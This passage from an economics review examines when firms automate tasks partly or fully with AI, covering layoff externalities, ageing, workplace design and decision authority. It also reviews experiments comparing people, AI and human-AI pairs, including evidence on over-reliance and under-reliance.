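Accuracy improves predictably with more data, longer training and a larger model, but each addition helps less than the one before. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. The labour saved grows roughly in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes, while the cost of removing it rises at an increasing rate. At some point the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the system matches human accuracy, partial automation is the cheapest option for the firm.

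Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to link accuracy to working time. If a zoologist has to identify which of 500 equally likely species appears in a photograph, a system that narrows the list to five equally likely species removes about three-quarters of the uncertainty. Li and colleagues assume that it also saves about three-quarters of the zoologist's time. They support this assumption with psychology experiments in which people take longer to react as the number of possible answers grows. The assumption is harder to justify for a difficult photograph, where telling the last five species apart may take longer than ruling out the other 495.

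Their experiments with image-recognition systems show how steeply the cost of automation rises as it replaces more labour. For a choice between two categories, a small system replaces about 80% of the labour on the visual part of the task. A medium system replaces 91%, but needs four times the data and about a hundred times the training computation. With 500 categories, the small system replaces only 35% and the medium one 75%, so complex tasks leave people much more work at any given budget.

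Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in the United States that depend partly on vision. They based the accuracy each task requires on a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. They found that firms acting separately would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when many firms use one system and split the cost of developing it, and firms that adopt AI in this way typically automate most of the task.

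Providers already sell general language models to many customers in this way, so the 11% is a poor guide to office work. The survey also dates from late 2023, and the estimate covers only computer vision.

Falling AI prices can also move the boundary. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The following invented example shows how such a fall could affect a firm that now pays people 100 for a task.

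| Arrangement | Pay for people | Cost of AI | Total | Total after AI costs fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI replaces 80% of the labour | 20 | 20 | 40 | 21.5 |
| AI replaces 95% of the labour | 5 | 45 | 50 | 8.5 |
| AI replaces all of the labour | 0 | 120 | 120 | 9.2 |

At the original prices, the firm stops at 80%. After prices fall 13-fold, it goes to 95%, and after a second 13-fold fall, full automation is cheapest, at about 0.7. The cost of accuracy still rises just as steeply in relative terms, but it is now small compared with wages at every level of accuracy.

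This weakens the conclusion of Li and colleagues that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. In their model, a system only has to match the accuracy of human workers, which has a finite cost, so a large enough fall in AI costs would make full automation worthwhile. Some costs may fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figure, though. Engineers' pay does not follow the price of computing, but in the model it affects whether a firm adopts AI, not how much of the task it automates. The cost of collecting data for a particular task rises with accuracy, so it could keep a firm at partial automation for longer. People would also keep any parts of the task that the AI cannot do at all, such as listening to an engine when the software works only from images.

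Partial automation does not protect jobs in this model either. Li and colleagues hold wages, output and the list of tasks fixed, and treat AI and human effort as perfect substitutes. Under those assumptions, a system that replaces 80% of the labour on a task cuts the hours of work on it by 80%. Workers would gain only through effects the model leaves out, such as higher output, better quality and new tasks.

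### The AI Layoff Trap

Li and colleagues consider one firm's costs, but when many firms automate at once, they lay off workers who are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find that competition can keep firms from limiting automation even when they foresee the loss of customers.

Their model has several identical firms that sell the same product. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the worker's tasks for 30, so a layoff saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that made the layoff loses only 5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 30. The firm therefore weighs its saving of 70 against a loss of 5 rather than the industry's full loss of 35.

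Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others, so integration costs limit how much each firm automates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, each of seven firms replaces 65% of its workers, although replacing 35% would maximize their combined profits. In general, if there are N firms and automating a task saves s but reduces industry sales by ℓ, each firm automates until the integration cost of the next task reaches s − ℓ/N. Firms acting together would stop at s − ℓ.

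The trap is easier to see when AI saves little. If AI costs 80 instead of 30 and integration is free, a layoff saves the firm 20. The firm loses only 5 in sales, so it gains 15, but the industry as a whole loses 35 in sales and ends up 15 worse off. Each firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, so they all automate and earn less than if none had. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

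This result depends on several assumptions. Displaced workers lose income that nothing replaces. They spend a larger share of their income on the industry's product than the owners do, and in the basic version the owners spend nothing on it. No firm is large enough to bear most of the lost sales itself. The model also holds wages, the number of firms and each firm's output fixed at first.

The distortion disappears under a monopoly, because the firm bears the whole loss of sales and takes it into account. It also disappears if displaced workers recover their full income, and it reverses if they move into better-paid jobs. In that case, each layoff increases spending on the industry's product, but the firm that laid off the worker receives only a fraction of the increase, so firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this reversal is the usual case, because studies of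 past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings.

They also relax most of the fixed assumptions. Lower wages make automation less attractive but do not remove the distortion once firms automate. The entry of new firms does not remove it either. More productive AI makes it worse, because each firm tries to take customers from its rivals and the gains cancel out. Spending by owners reduces the distortion. In the example where AI costs 30, it would disappear if owners spent at least half of their profits on the industry's product.

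I find it convincing that lost sales can cause harm, but I am less convinced by the size of the harm. Output never falls in the basic model. Weaker demand lowers the price, so customers who still have an income buy the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the fall in profits and wages in money, and acknowledge in the version with more productive AI that this understates what people can buy. They also argue that the problem would be larger in a model with many industries, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But owners and AI suppliers also spend their gains, and those purchases would support demand in other industries.

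Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a vulnerability and do not claim it is already happening. Mass layoffs alongside falling profits would be the telltale sign, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

### Automation in an ageing economy

Japan seems likely to avoid the trap. If employers are short of workers, anyone AI displaces should find another job quickly and recover most of the lost income. But the broader claim that a labour shortage makes automation harmless needs a model in which the population ages while AI spreads.

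*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models an economy of workers and retirees, using figures for the United States. Workers choose how much to save and how many children to have, and firms produce with labour, physical capital and AI. How AI affects pay depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. If this is 2, firms respond to a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of AI by using 2% more AI per hour of labour. A higher elasticity means AI replaces people more easily.

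In the model, labour's share of income falls as AI expands if the elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above about 3.03. Between these thresholds, workers earn more than before but receive a smaller share of output. Wabenga Yango sets the elasticity at 2, within this range. With physical capital and hours of work held constant, 10% more AI then raises output per worker by 1.38%. Displacement offsets 1.03 percentage points of that gain, so wages rise by 0.35%.

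The evidence that the real elasticity is below 3.03 is thin. Wabenga Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce and relies on estimates for capital in general, which are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 and at most about 1.3. Those estimates describe economies whose capital was largely buildings, vehicles and machinery. An AI agent that completes a whole software assignment may replace a programmer far more easily than that kind of capital replaces workers.

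The threshold of 3.03 depends on assuming an elasticity of exactly 1 between physical capital and the combination of labour and AI. In a more general version of the model, Wabenga Yango shows that the threshold is proportional to this elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5, which is within the range of the general estimates, the threshold would be only about 1.5. An expansion of AI would then lower wages even at Wabenga Yango's preferred value of 2 for the elasticity between labour and AI.

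Ageing raises wages in this model through a separate mechanism. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which gives firms more capital per worker and makes each worker more productive. A small rise in longevity raises wages by up to about 0.14%. But in the main version of the model, the wage threshold depends only on the technology, not on the number of workers. If AI is a close enough substitute for workers to lower wages, it therefore lowers them in an ageing economy too, although the extra capital offsets part or all of the loss.

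A shrinking workforce can also hide displacement by raising average pay. In the worked example, the wage bill fell by about 7%. If the number of workers fell by 10% over the same period and output still rose by 12%, average pay would rise by nearly 4%. An official who looked only at average pay would see no sign of the tasks that people had lost.

Scarce labour makes automation more likely. In the model of Li and colleagues, higher wages increase the saving from each improvement in accuracy, so firms move further towards full automation. Wabenga Yango cites research finding that the countries with the most older people relative to workers also have the most robots per worker. A labour shortage may therefore reduce the harm from each displaced job but increase the number of jobs AI displaces.

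The claim about Japan is weakest for someone like the accounts clerk in Osaka, whose skills may not match the vacancies. Wabenga Yango's model has only one kind of worker and no delays in finding a job, so it cannot represent that person. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include the income that displaced workers recover, but the model's user has to supply the figure. In Japan, that figure depends on whether a displaced clerk can work as a carer or driver, and on how much less those jobs pay.

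## Models of workplace design and decision authority

Two factories can buy the same software at the same price and get very different results. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) attributes the difference to the workplace around the software and offers a formal model of that workplace, written for Society 5.0. Economic models of automation usually treat what AI adds to a worker's output as a property of the technology.

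Espinal Maya starts by comparing two hypothetical manufacturers. In firm A, the AI's recommendations go to supervisors, who decide whether to act and pass instructions to the operators. Nobody collects the operators' corrections. In firm B, the operators see the reasons for each recommendation, can follow or override it, and send corrections back. Managers review the division of tasks every quarter. In this example, firm B is more productive and loses fewer staff. Espinal Maya bases the example on experiments in customer support and consulting, but those mostly compared people with and without AI, so they cannot isolate the effect of workplace design.

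### The design multiplier

The central equation is:

φ(D, W) = φ0(D) × g(W, H^A)

- φ (phi) is the augmentation multiplier, the boost that workers actually get from AI.
- D is the amount of AI the firm has installed.
- φ0(D) is the boost the technology could give. It equals 1 with no AI and rises towards a ceiling as the firm installs more.
- W is a set of five scores for the design of the workplace.
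- H^A is the workers' "augmentable" skill, meaning cognitive skill that AI makes more productive, such as judgement under uncertainty. Espinal Maya separates it from physical skill (H^P) and routine cognitive skill (H^C).
- g is the design multiplier. It equals 1 in an ordinary "automation-centred" workplace, less in a badly designed one and more in a better one.

The five scores in W cover different parts of the job:

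- **AI interface:** whether workers can see the AI's reasoning, notice its errors and override it.
- **Decision authority:** whether the person doing the task can act on the AI's advice or has to wait for a supervisor.
- **Task orchestration:** how the firm divides a workflow between people and AI, and whether workers still see a whole piece of work.
- **Learning loops:** whether workers learn from the AI and their corrections improve it.
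- **Psychosocial environment:** stress, surveillance, autonomy and the meaning people find in their work.

Suppose two nursing homes each have ten carers and the same software, with φ0 at 1.5. In the first home, g is 0.8, so φ is 1.2. In the second, g is 1.2, so φ is 1.8. If each carer's skill and the amount of AI both count as 1, the carers produce 12 units of AI-assisted work in the first home and 18 in the second, which is 50% more.

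In the full production function, AI-assisted work equals φ × the number of workers × H^A × D. Including D looks like a mistake, because D is zero in a firm with no AI, so workers with augmentable skill would produce nothing there.

Measuring H^A is also difficult. A companion paper, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), uses a language model to score 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much generative AI could help a person with each task. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Every accountant therefore gets the same score, however skilled, which fits poorly with a theory in which a firm's H^A rises as its workers learn.

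### Human-centricity as a matter of profit

Writers on Society 5.0 often call for "human-centric" technology without saying how to recognise it. Espinal Maya proposes a test under which a workplace is human-centric if raising any of its five design scores would raise φ (∂φ/∂W_k > 0 for every k from 1 to 5). Espinal Maya presents this as an economic definition, not a moral one.

In the model, a higher score raises φ in every workplace by assumption, so every workplace passes the test, including firm A. The propositions rely on a more useful test, which is whether a firm scores above the automation-centred benchmark on all five dimensions.

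Without that assumption, the definition can give perverse results. A nursing home might give its carers so much control over their work that any more would reduce output. It would fail the test, while a home that gave its carers almost no control could pass. The definition also leaves out dignity and consent. Carers may object to sensors that log their movements even if the sensors raise output, and a resident may not want a robot in her room. Society 5.0 is supposed to serve residents too, but the equation includes them only through what the carers produce.

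Espinal Maya's first proposition is that a firm maximises profit by exceeding the benchmark on all five scores if augmentable skill makes up a large enough share of the workforce's cognitive skill, H^A/(H^A + H^C). If the share is low enough, the automation-centred design is more profitable. In the nursing-home example, suppose the better design costs 4 units more. With ten carers it adds 6 units of work and pays for itself, but with five it adds only 3 and loses money. As the example suggests, the total amount of augmentable work matters as well as its share, so good design may be profitable for a large firm but not for a small one with the same mix of skills.

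The second proposition is that firms invest too little in design because some of the benefits go to others. Workers take their new skills to other employers, competitors copy good ideas, and the public health system saves money when work causes less illness. Espinal Maya recommends a subsidy equal to the benefit the firm cannot capture. The case is weaker where firms can recover the cost of training by paying people less while they learn.

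The third proposition describes an "automation trap". A firm whose workers have little augmentable skill chooses an automation-centred design because it is cheaper. The workers then learn little and lose some of the skill they had, so the same design remains the cheapest. In a firm that starts with more skilled workers, better design and greater skill can reinforce each other.

Suppose skill is measured from 0 to 100. At a skill level of 30, the firm chooses a design that can sustain only 25, so skill falls until it settles at 20. At 50, it chooses a design that can sustain 55, so skill rises until it settles at 60. The tipping point is 40. Investment in education, a subsidy for better design or a legal minimum standard could push a firm stuck below 40 past that point.

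But the trap depends on the numbers. If every design sustained 10 points more, a firm at 30 would move towards 35 and keep climbing. For there to be two stable outcomes, the curve must cross the line between rising and falling skill three times. Espinal Maya's proof describes how the curve bends but does not show that it must cross three times. The proposition shows that a trap is possible, but data would be needed to tell whether real firms are in one.

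### What the evidence can support

Espinal Maya's literature review began with 6,096 records from Scopus, a database of academic publications. Automated screening reduced them to 3,369, and a scoring system selected the top 120. Of these, 87 deal with the psychosocial environment, 22 with learning loops, 17 with interfaces, 14 with decision authority and 4 with task orchestration.

These counts are a poor guide to how much research exists. Papers scored higher if they were cited more, were recent and engaged with the five dimensions, and the search on psychosocial topics returned about four times as many records as the search on decision authority. The review is also hard to check, because Espinal Maya credits the review's most-cited paper with 647 citations, but the reference leads to Espinal Maya's own 2026 working paper.

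Espinal Maya nevertheless concludes that decision authority is the "binding constraint" on the move to Society 5.0, partly because it has "the thinnest evidence base". But a shortage of studies shows what researchers have neglected, which may have little to do with what holds firms back. By the same reasoning, task orchestration would be a stronger candidate, since it has only four papers. The equations don't single out authority either, since all five scores enter them in the same way. Espinal Maya makes the testable prediction that authority will have a larger effect on productivity than the other four, but has no data to test it.

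The statistical evidence comes from a 2019–2020 survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers. The public figures are averages for 55 sectors, and the main regression uses 44 of them. Espinal Maya's proxy for workplace design combines the shares of firms that use performance indicators, production targets, bonuses and promotion on merit. None of these measures who can act on an AI's advice, since a factory can have targets and bonuses and still leave every decision to supervisors. The survey also predates the spread of generative AI, and the technology spending it records is not specific to AI.

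In the regression, the link between technology spending and the share of firms that innovate is stronger in sectors with better management (interaction coefficient 0.304, standard error 0.103). The estimated link is zero at a management score of 0.50, almost exactly the manufacturing average. Below that score, higher spending is associated with less innovation, other things equal. This pattern is consistent with the idea that management matters, but sector averages cannot show that better management causes technology spending to lead to more innovation.

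The trap would also require the gains from better management to accelerate over some range. Across the four quarters of sectors ranked by management score, the share of innovators rises almost in a straight line, by about 0.75 to 0.8 percentage points for each 0.01 on the score. Espinal Maya nevertheless sees a hint of acceleration because the share is 2.2 times as high in the best-managed quarter as in the worst-managed one.

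To collect better data, Espinal Maya proposes the Workplace Augmentation Design Index, a 36-item questionnaire for managers and workers. Nobody has yet tested it in the field, but the plan is to pilot it in 30 firms and then validate it in at least 200. Its most promising feature is that it compares managers' and workers' answers about authority, which could reveal firms where workers can't use their formal right to decide. One item asks whether frontline workers can act on AI recommendations without a supervisor's approval. A worker who accepts every recommendation without reading it could truthfully say yes, so researchers would also need records of how often workers override the AI and whether those overrides are correct.

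### Why a firm might keep a decision with a person

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. For example, a nurse may approve a software-generated list of three residents who need a doctor without learning that the software had screened out a fourth.

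Formal authority still affects how hard people work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give the final say to an employee or to an AI. The firm and the employee prefer different projects. The AI identifies the firm's preferred project with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee can also learn about the projects, but only with effort. Whoever has the final say chooses a project if they know the options, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.

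In an invented example, the firm's favourite project is worth 100 to the firm and 25 to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth 95 to the firm and 50 to the employee. The AI finds the firm's favourite 70% of the time, and the cost of the employee's effort is 50 times the square of the chance of success.

| | Employee has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employee learns the options | 32.5% | 15% |
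| Firm's expected gain | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| Firm's expected gain if the employee's chance stayed at 32.5% | 78.1 | 79.3 |

The AI makes the better choice for the firm when it knows the options, so giving it the final say would benefit the firm if the employee kept working as hard. But the employee's knowledge would then matter only in the 30% of cases where the AI found nothing, so the employee would put in less effort. The firm does better to leave the decision with the employee until the AI's success rate reaches about 94%.

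A firm may not know that rate in advance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about its performance arrives. But an employee who expects to lose authority over a decision soon may see less point in learning to make it well.

A better AI can leave the firm worse off. Without an AI, an employee whose own gains were twice as large would learn all the options, and the firm would earn 95. With the 70% AI, the same employee would rely partly on it, and the firm would earn only about 86. Athey and colleagues show that a firm might therefore prefer a less reliable AI. It might even choose an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the employee dislikes enough to work hard to avoid them, so employees who keep authority may still be treated badly.

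Espinal Maya cites this model to explain why firms hesitate to give authority to workers who use AI. But the model implies nearly the opposite, since a firm that needs effort from its workers has a selfish reason to leave decisions with them. If this effect is strong, firms may under-invest in worker authority by less than Espinal Maya expects.

An experiment with recruiters supports part of the mechanism. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and varied the quality of the AI that advised some of them. According to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the worse AI made more effort, spent more time on each résumé, and judged applications more accurately than those with the better AI. The experiment did not vary who had the final say, so it does not test whether authority itself makes people work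 harder.

Paying employees for accuracy may not keep them checking an AI's work. If the AI makes errors in 10% of cases, an employee who catches them all raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. If it makes errors in 1%, catching them all adds only 1 point, so the firm has to pay ten times as much per point to offer the same reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

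Employees may also hand over tasks that they would do better than the AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker does this whenever the expected loss to the organisation is smaller than the effort the worker saves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for independent decisions to counter such over-reliance. But firms can also discourage reliance too much. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who sometimes keep their own answer when the AI's is more likely to be right, because their evaluators penalise visible reliance on AI. These models support Espinal Maya's broader point that the same AI can produce different results in different workplaces, although the differences here come from rewards, which the five design scores largely leave out.

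### Assigning tasks by cost and risk

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, leave decision rights aside and ask who should do a task. Their rule is that moving work from a person to an AI lowers a firm's risk-adjusted cost if, and only if:

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk

Here λ is the weight the firm gives to risk. The AI's cost includes its running costs and a share of its development costs, which shrinks as the firm uses the system more widely. The AI's risk combines unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. A person's risk includes mistakes, absence and leaving the firm.

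Suppose a person costs 100 and has a risk score of 10, while an AI costs 40 and has a risk score of 50. Each total is the cost plus λ times the risk score. With λ at 1, the totals are 110 for the person and 90 for the AI, so the firm uses the AI. With λ at 2, they are 120 and 140, so it uses the person. A retailer and a hospital that weigh risk differently could therefore make opposite choices about the same software.

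In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, a firm gives the whole task to either people or AI, whichever is cheaper, unless their costs are equal or a rule requires a split. Partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the model of Li and colleagues, but it has no advantage here because Banerjee and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the share of the task. A firm can still use both people and AI, but on different tasks.

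The model also implies that, above some threshold, more skilled workers are easier to replace because they cost more. This follows from its assumption that a task is worth the same whoever does it. That assumption may suit copying figures from an invoice, where extra skill adds little, but it suits medical diagnosis much less well. Espinal Maya reaches almost the opposite conclusion by assuming that augmentable skill raises the return to good design.

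Middle managers may be especially exposed to automation. Replacing someone near the top of a firm saves more money, but senior roles are harder to automate because they carry more responsibility and legal risk. The pressure to automate peaks in the middle if, moving down the hierarchy, these obstacles first drop sharply and the savings then shrink faster than the obstacles do. Banerjee and colleagues assume this pattern rather than deriving it from their cost equations.

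*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks how much efficiency firms would give up if people had to make the final decisions. The model of Banerjee and colleagues can be used to calculate the cost of a related rule, which requires people to do at least 20% of a task. When the AI is cheaper, the firm gives people exactly 20%, which raises the cost from 90 to 94 in the example with λ at 1. But this calculation treats the quality of the person's work as fixed. In the model of Athey and colleagues, quality depends on effort. Employees have little reason to make an effort if their judgement rarely changes the outcome, so the firm could pay the extra 4 and get almost no human scrutiny in return.

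## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

A person hired to check an AI's decisions may examine them carefully or approve them without much thought, and we can't tell which from theory alone. The most informative experiments test the same cases with people alone, with the AI alone, and with people using the AI.

### Why the baseline matters

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 cases, a person working alone gets 80 right, the AI alone gets 90 and the two together get 86. The pair lacks synergy because it gets four fewer cases right than the AI alone. Researchers who never tested the AI by itself would report a success, because the pair gets six more cases right than the person.

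The right baseline depends on the choice someone has to make. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it. An insurer that is free to automate a routine decision needs to know whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

The totals also hide how far the two partners' mistakes overlap. Suppose that, working separately, they produce these results:

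| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 |

The person is right on six of the AI's ten errors, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 96 cases right. The pair gets only 86. This could happen if the person corrected three of the AI's errors, accepted three others that they would have got right alone, and overruled seven correct answers (90 + 3 − 7 = 86). Over-reliance (accepting bad advice) then loses three cases and under-reliance (rejecting good advice) loses seven, so telling the person to be more sceptical of the AI would probably make the pair less accurate.

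### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This puts different measures, such as accuracy in diagnosis and error in price forecasts, on one scale, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

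On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The invented pair showed the same pattern.

The average difference between people and AI working together and the better of the two working alone was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

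Which partner was better alone mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, pairs beat both partners, with an average g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate each time. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

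In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the averages describe this arrangement much better than others. The experiments end in June 2023, and most used older predictive systems rather than generative AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the researchers' earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the second difference falls to −0.20.

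Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* come with a score for the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of them cannot be used to detect a loss like the one in the invented example. The agents may also have made mistakes. When a second AI re-examined 30 decisions about which papers to include, it agreed with 83% of them. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments probably used models that are now well behind the best.

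In the newer review, generative AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but performed about as well as they did on creation tasks. The better results for creation in the 2024 review may therefore be partly because the AI was weak at those tasks. If so, those results will fade as AI improves.

### The missing feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 average is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the review told participants which of their answers were right.

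Compared with the better of the two partners working alone, people and AI together averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help people only if they can find out whether the explanations were good.

The evidence for this is weak. The interval around the 0.12 runs from −0.28 to 0.34, and only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason. Berger and colleagues make the same point and call for experiments that vary the feedback.

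Even if feedback works, many jobs don't provide it. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but a recruiter never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Why pairs fall short of the better partner

The evidence is clearest for over-reliance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that both people and AI often get wrong. Committees of three people, voting without help, got 62.5% right, and the AI model Sonnet got 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

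Shi and colleagues then showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. The committees improved by 7.3 percentage points on questions that Sonnet alone got right, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Seeing Sonnet's answers made people more likely to choose them, whether right or wrong, so people contributed much less than they could have.

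Having several answers to choose from did not protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, less often than if they had picked at random. They couldn't see which answer was the model's top one, so perhaps its argument for the wrong answer was more persuasive. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups.

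People have a similar problem when they check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, meaning faults with no obvious sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Telling them to be more careful might achieve little, because they need to know which test would reveal the error.

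Under-reliance probably helps explain why doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in a much-cited trial by Goh and colleagues. The researchers gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors stuck to a first impression and dismissed correct suggestions, or wrote poor prompts, but the trial did not test these explanations.

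*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial of 70 clinicians that changed the order of work. The clinician and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from either AI-assisted group. Clinicians using the new routine gained a good part of the AI's advantage, whereas doctors in the earlier trial had gained hardly any. The cases and the AI also differed between the trials, so the routine may not explain the whole difference. Neither trial found synergy or showed how the doctors would perform later without the AI.

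Pairs can also gain from information that only the person has, but many experiments exclude it by design. In the bird and hotel-review experiments, people and AI judged the same photographs and texts. In a nursing home, the software may detect that a resident has stopped coming to meals, while the carer knows that the resident's husband has just died. A test that gave both only the meal records would miss the carer's main contribution. Laboratory results may therefore understate what people add at work, though this advantage shrinks when someone enters the missing fact into the system.

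Human-AI pairs do badly when both partners do the whole task and the person then picks an answer. The alternative is to give each partner the parts it does better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect compared with the better partner alone was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but again did not show that the division caused them. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said that firms should redesign the whole process rather than just hand out subtasks.

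Splitting a task badly can leave out the question it was meant to answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI break hard questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This raised people's accuracy by 10 points on questions that required looking up facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not improve their ability to detect deception, probably because the AI divided those cases into questions about what a conversation said, so nobody judged whether the speaker was lying.

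Software could instead choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Xu and colleagues tried this by comparing how confident the person and the AI were. The combination got 69.3% right, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

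These causes also interact. In *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identified 24 factors in studies from 2018 to 2024 and found them closely interdependent. A change that reduces over-reliance among novices could easily increase under-reliance among experts.

### Advice and conversation

In most of the experiments so far, advice went in one direction, whereas chatbot users can question the advice they get. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the answers right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.

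People improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved by 16 points with Llama, although Llama alone did worse than the average person. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice with explanations but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from choosing perfectly between the person and the AI.

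The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that conversation helps people find errors. The two groups answered different questions with different AI systems, and people were not randomly assigned to converse or receive advice. A conversation also gives the AI a second attempt. If a person writes "are you sure?" and the AI corrects itself, the pair correctly answers a question that the AI got wrong alone, even if the person knows no physics.

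The study also found that working well with AI is partly a separate skill from working well alone. People who scored highest alone tended to do well with the AI, but solo ability could not predict at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with it. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the AI had did better with it, but not alone. An employer who appoints the best solo performer to supervise an AI may therefore overlook someone who would work better with it.

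### Field experiments on output

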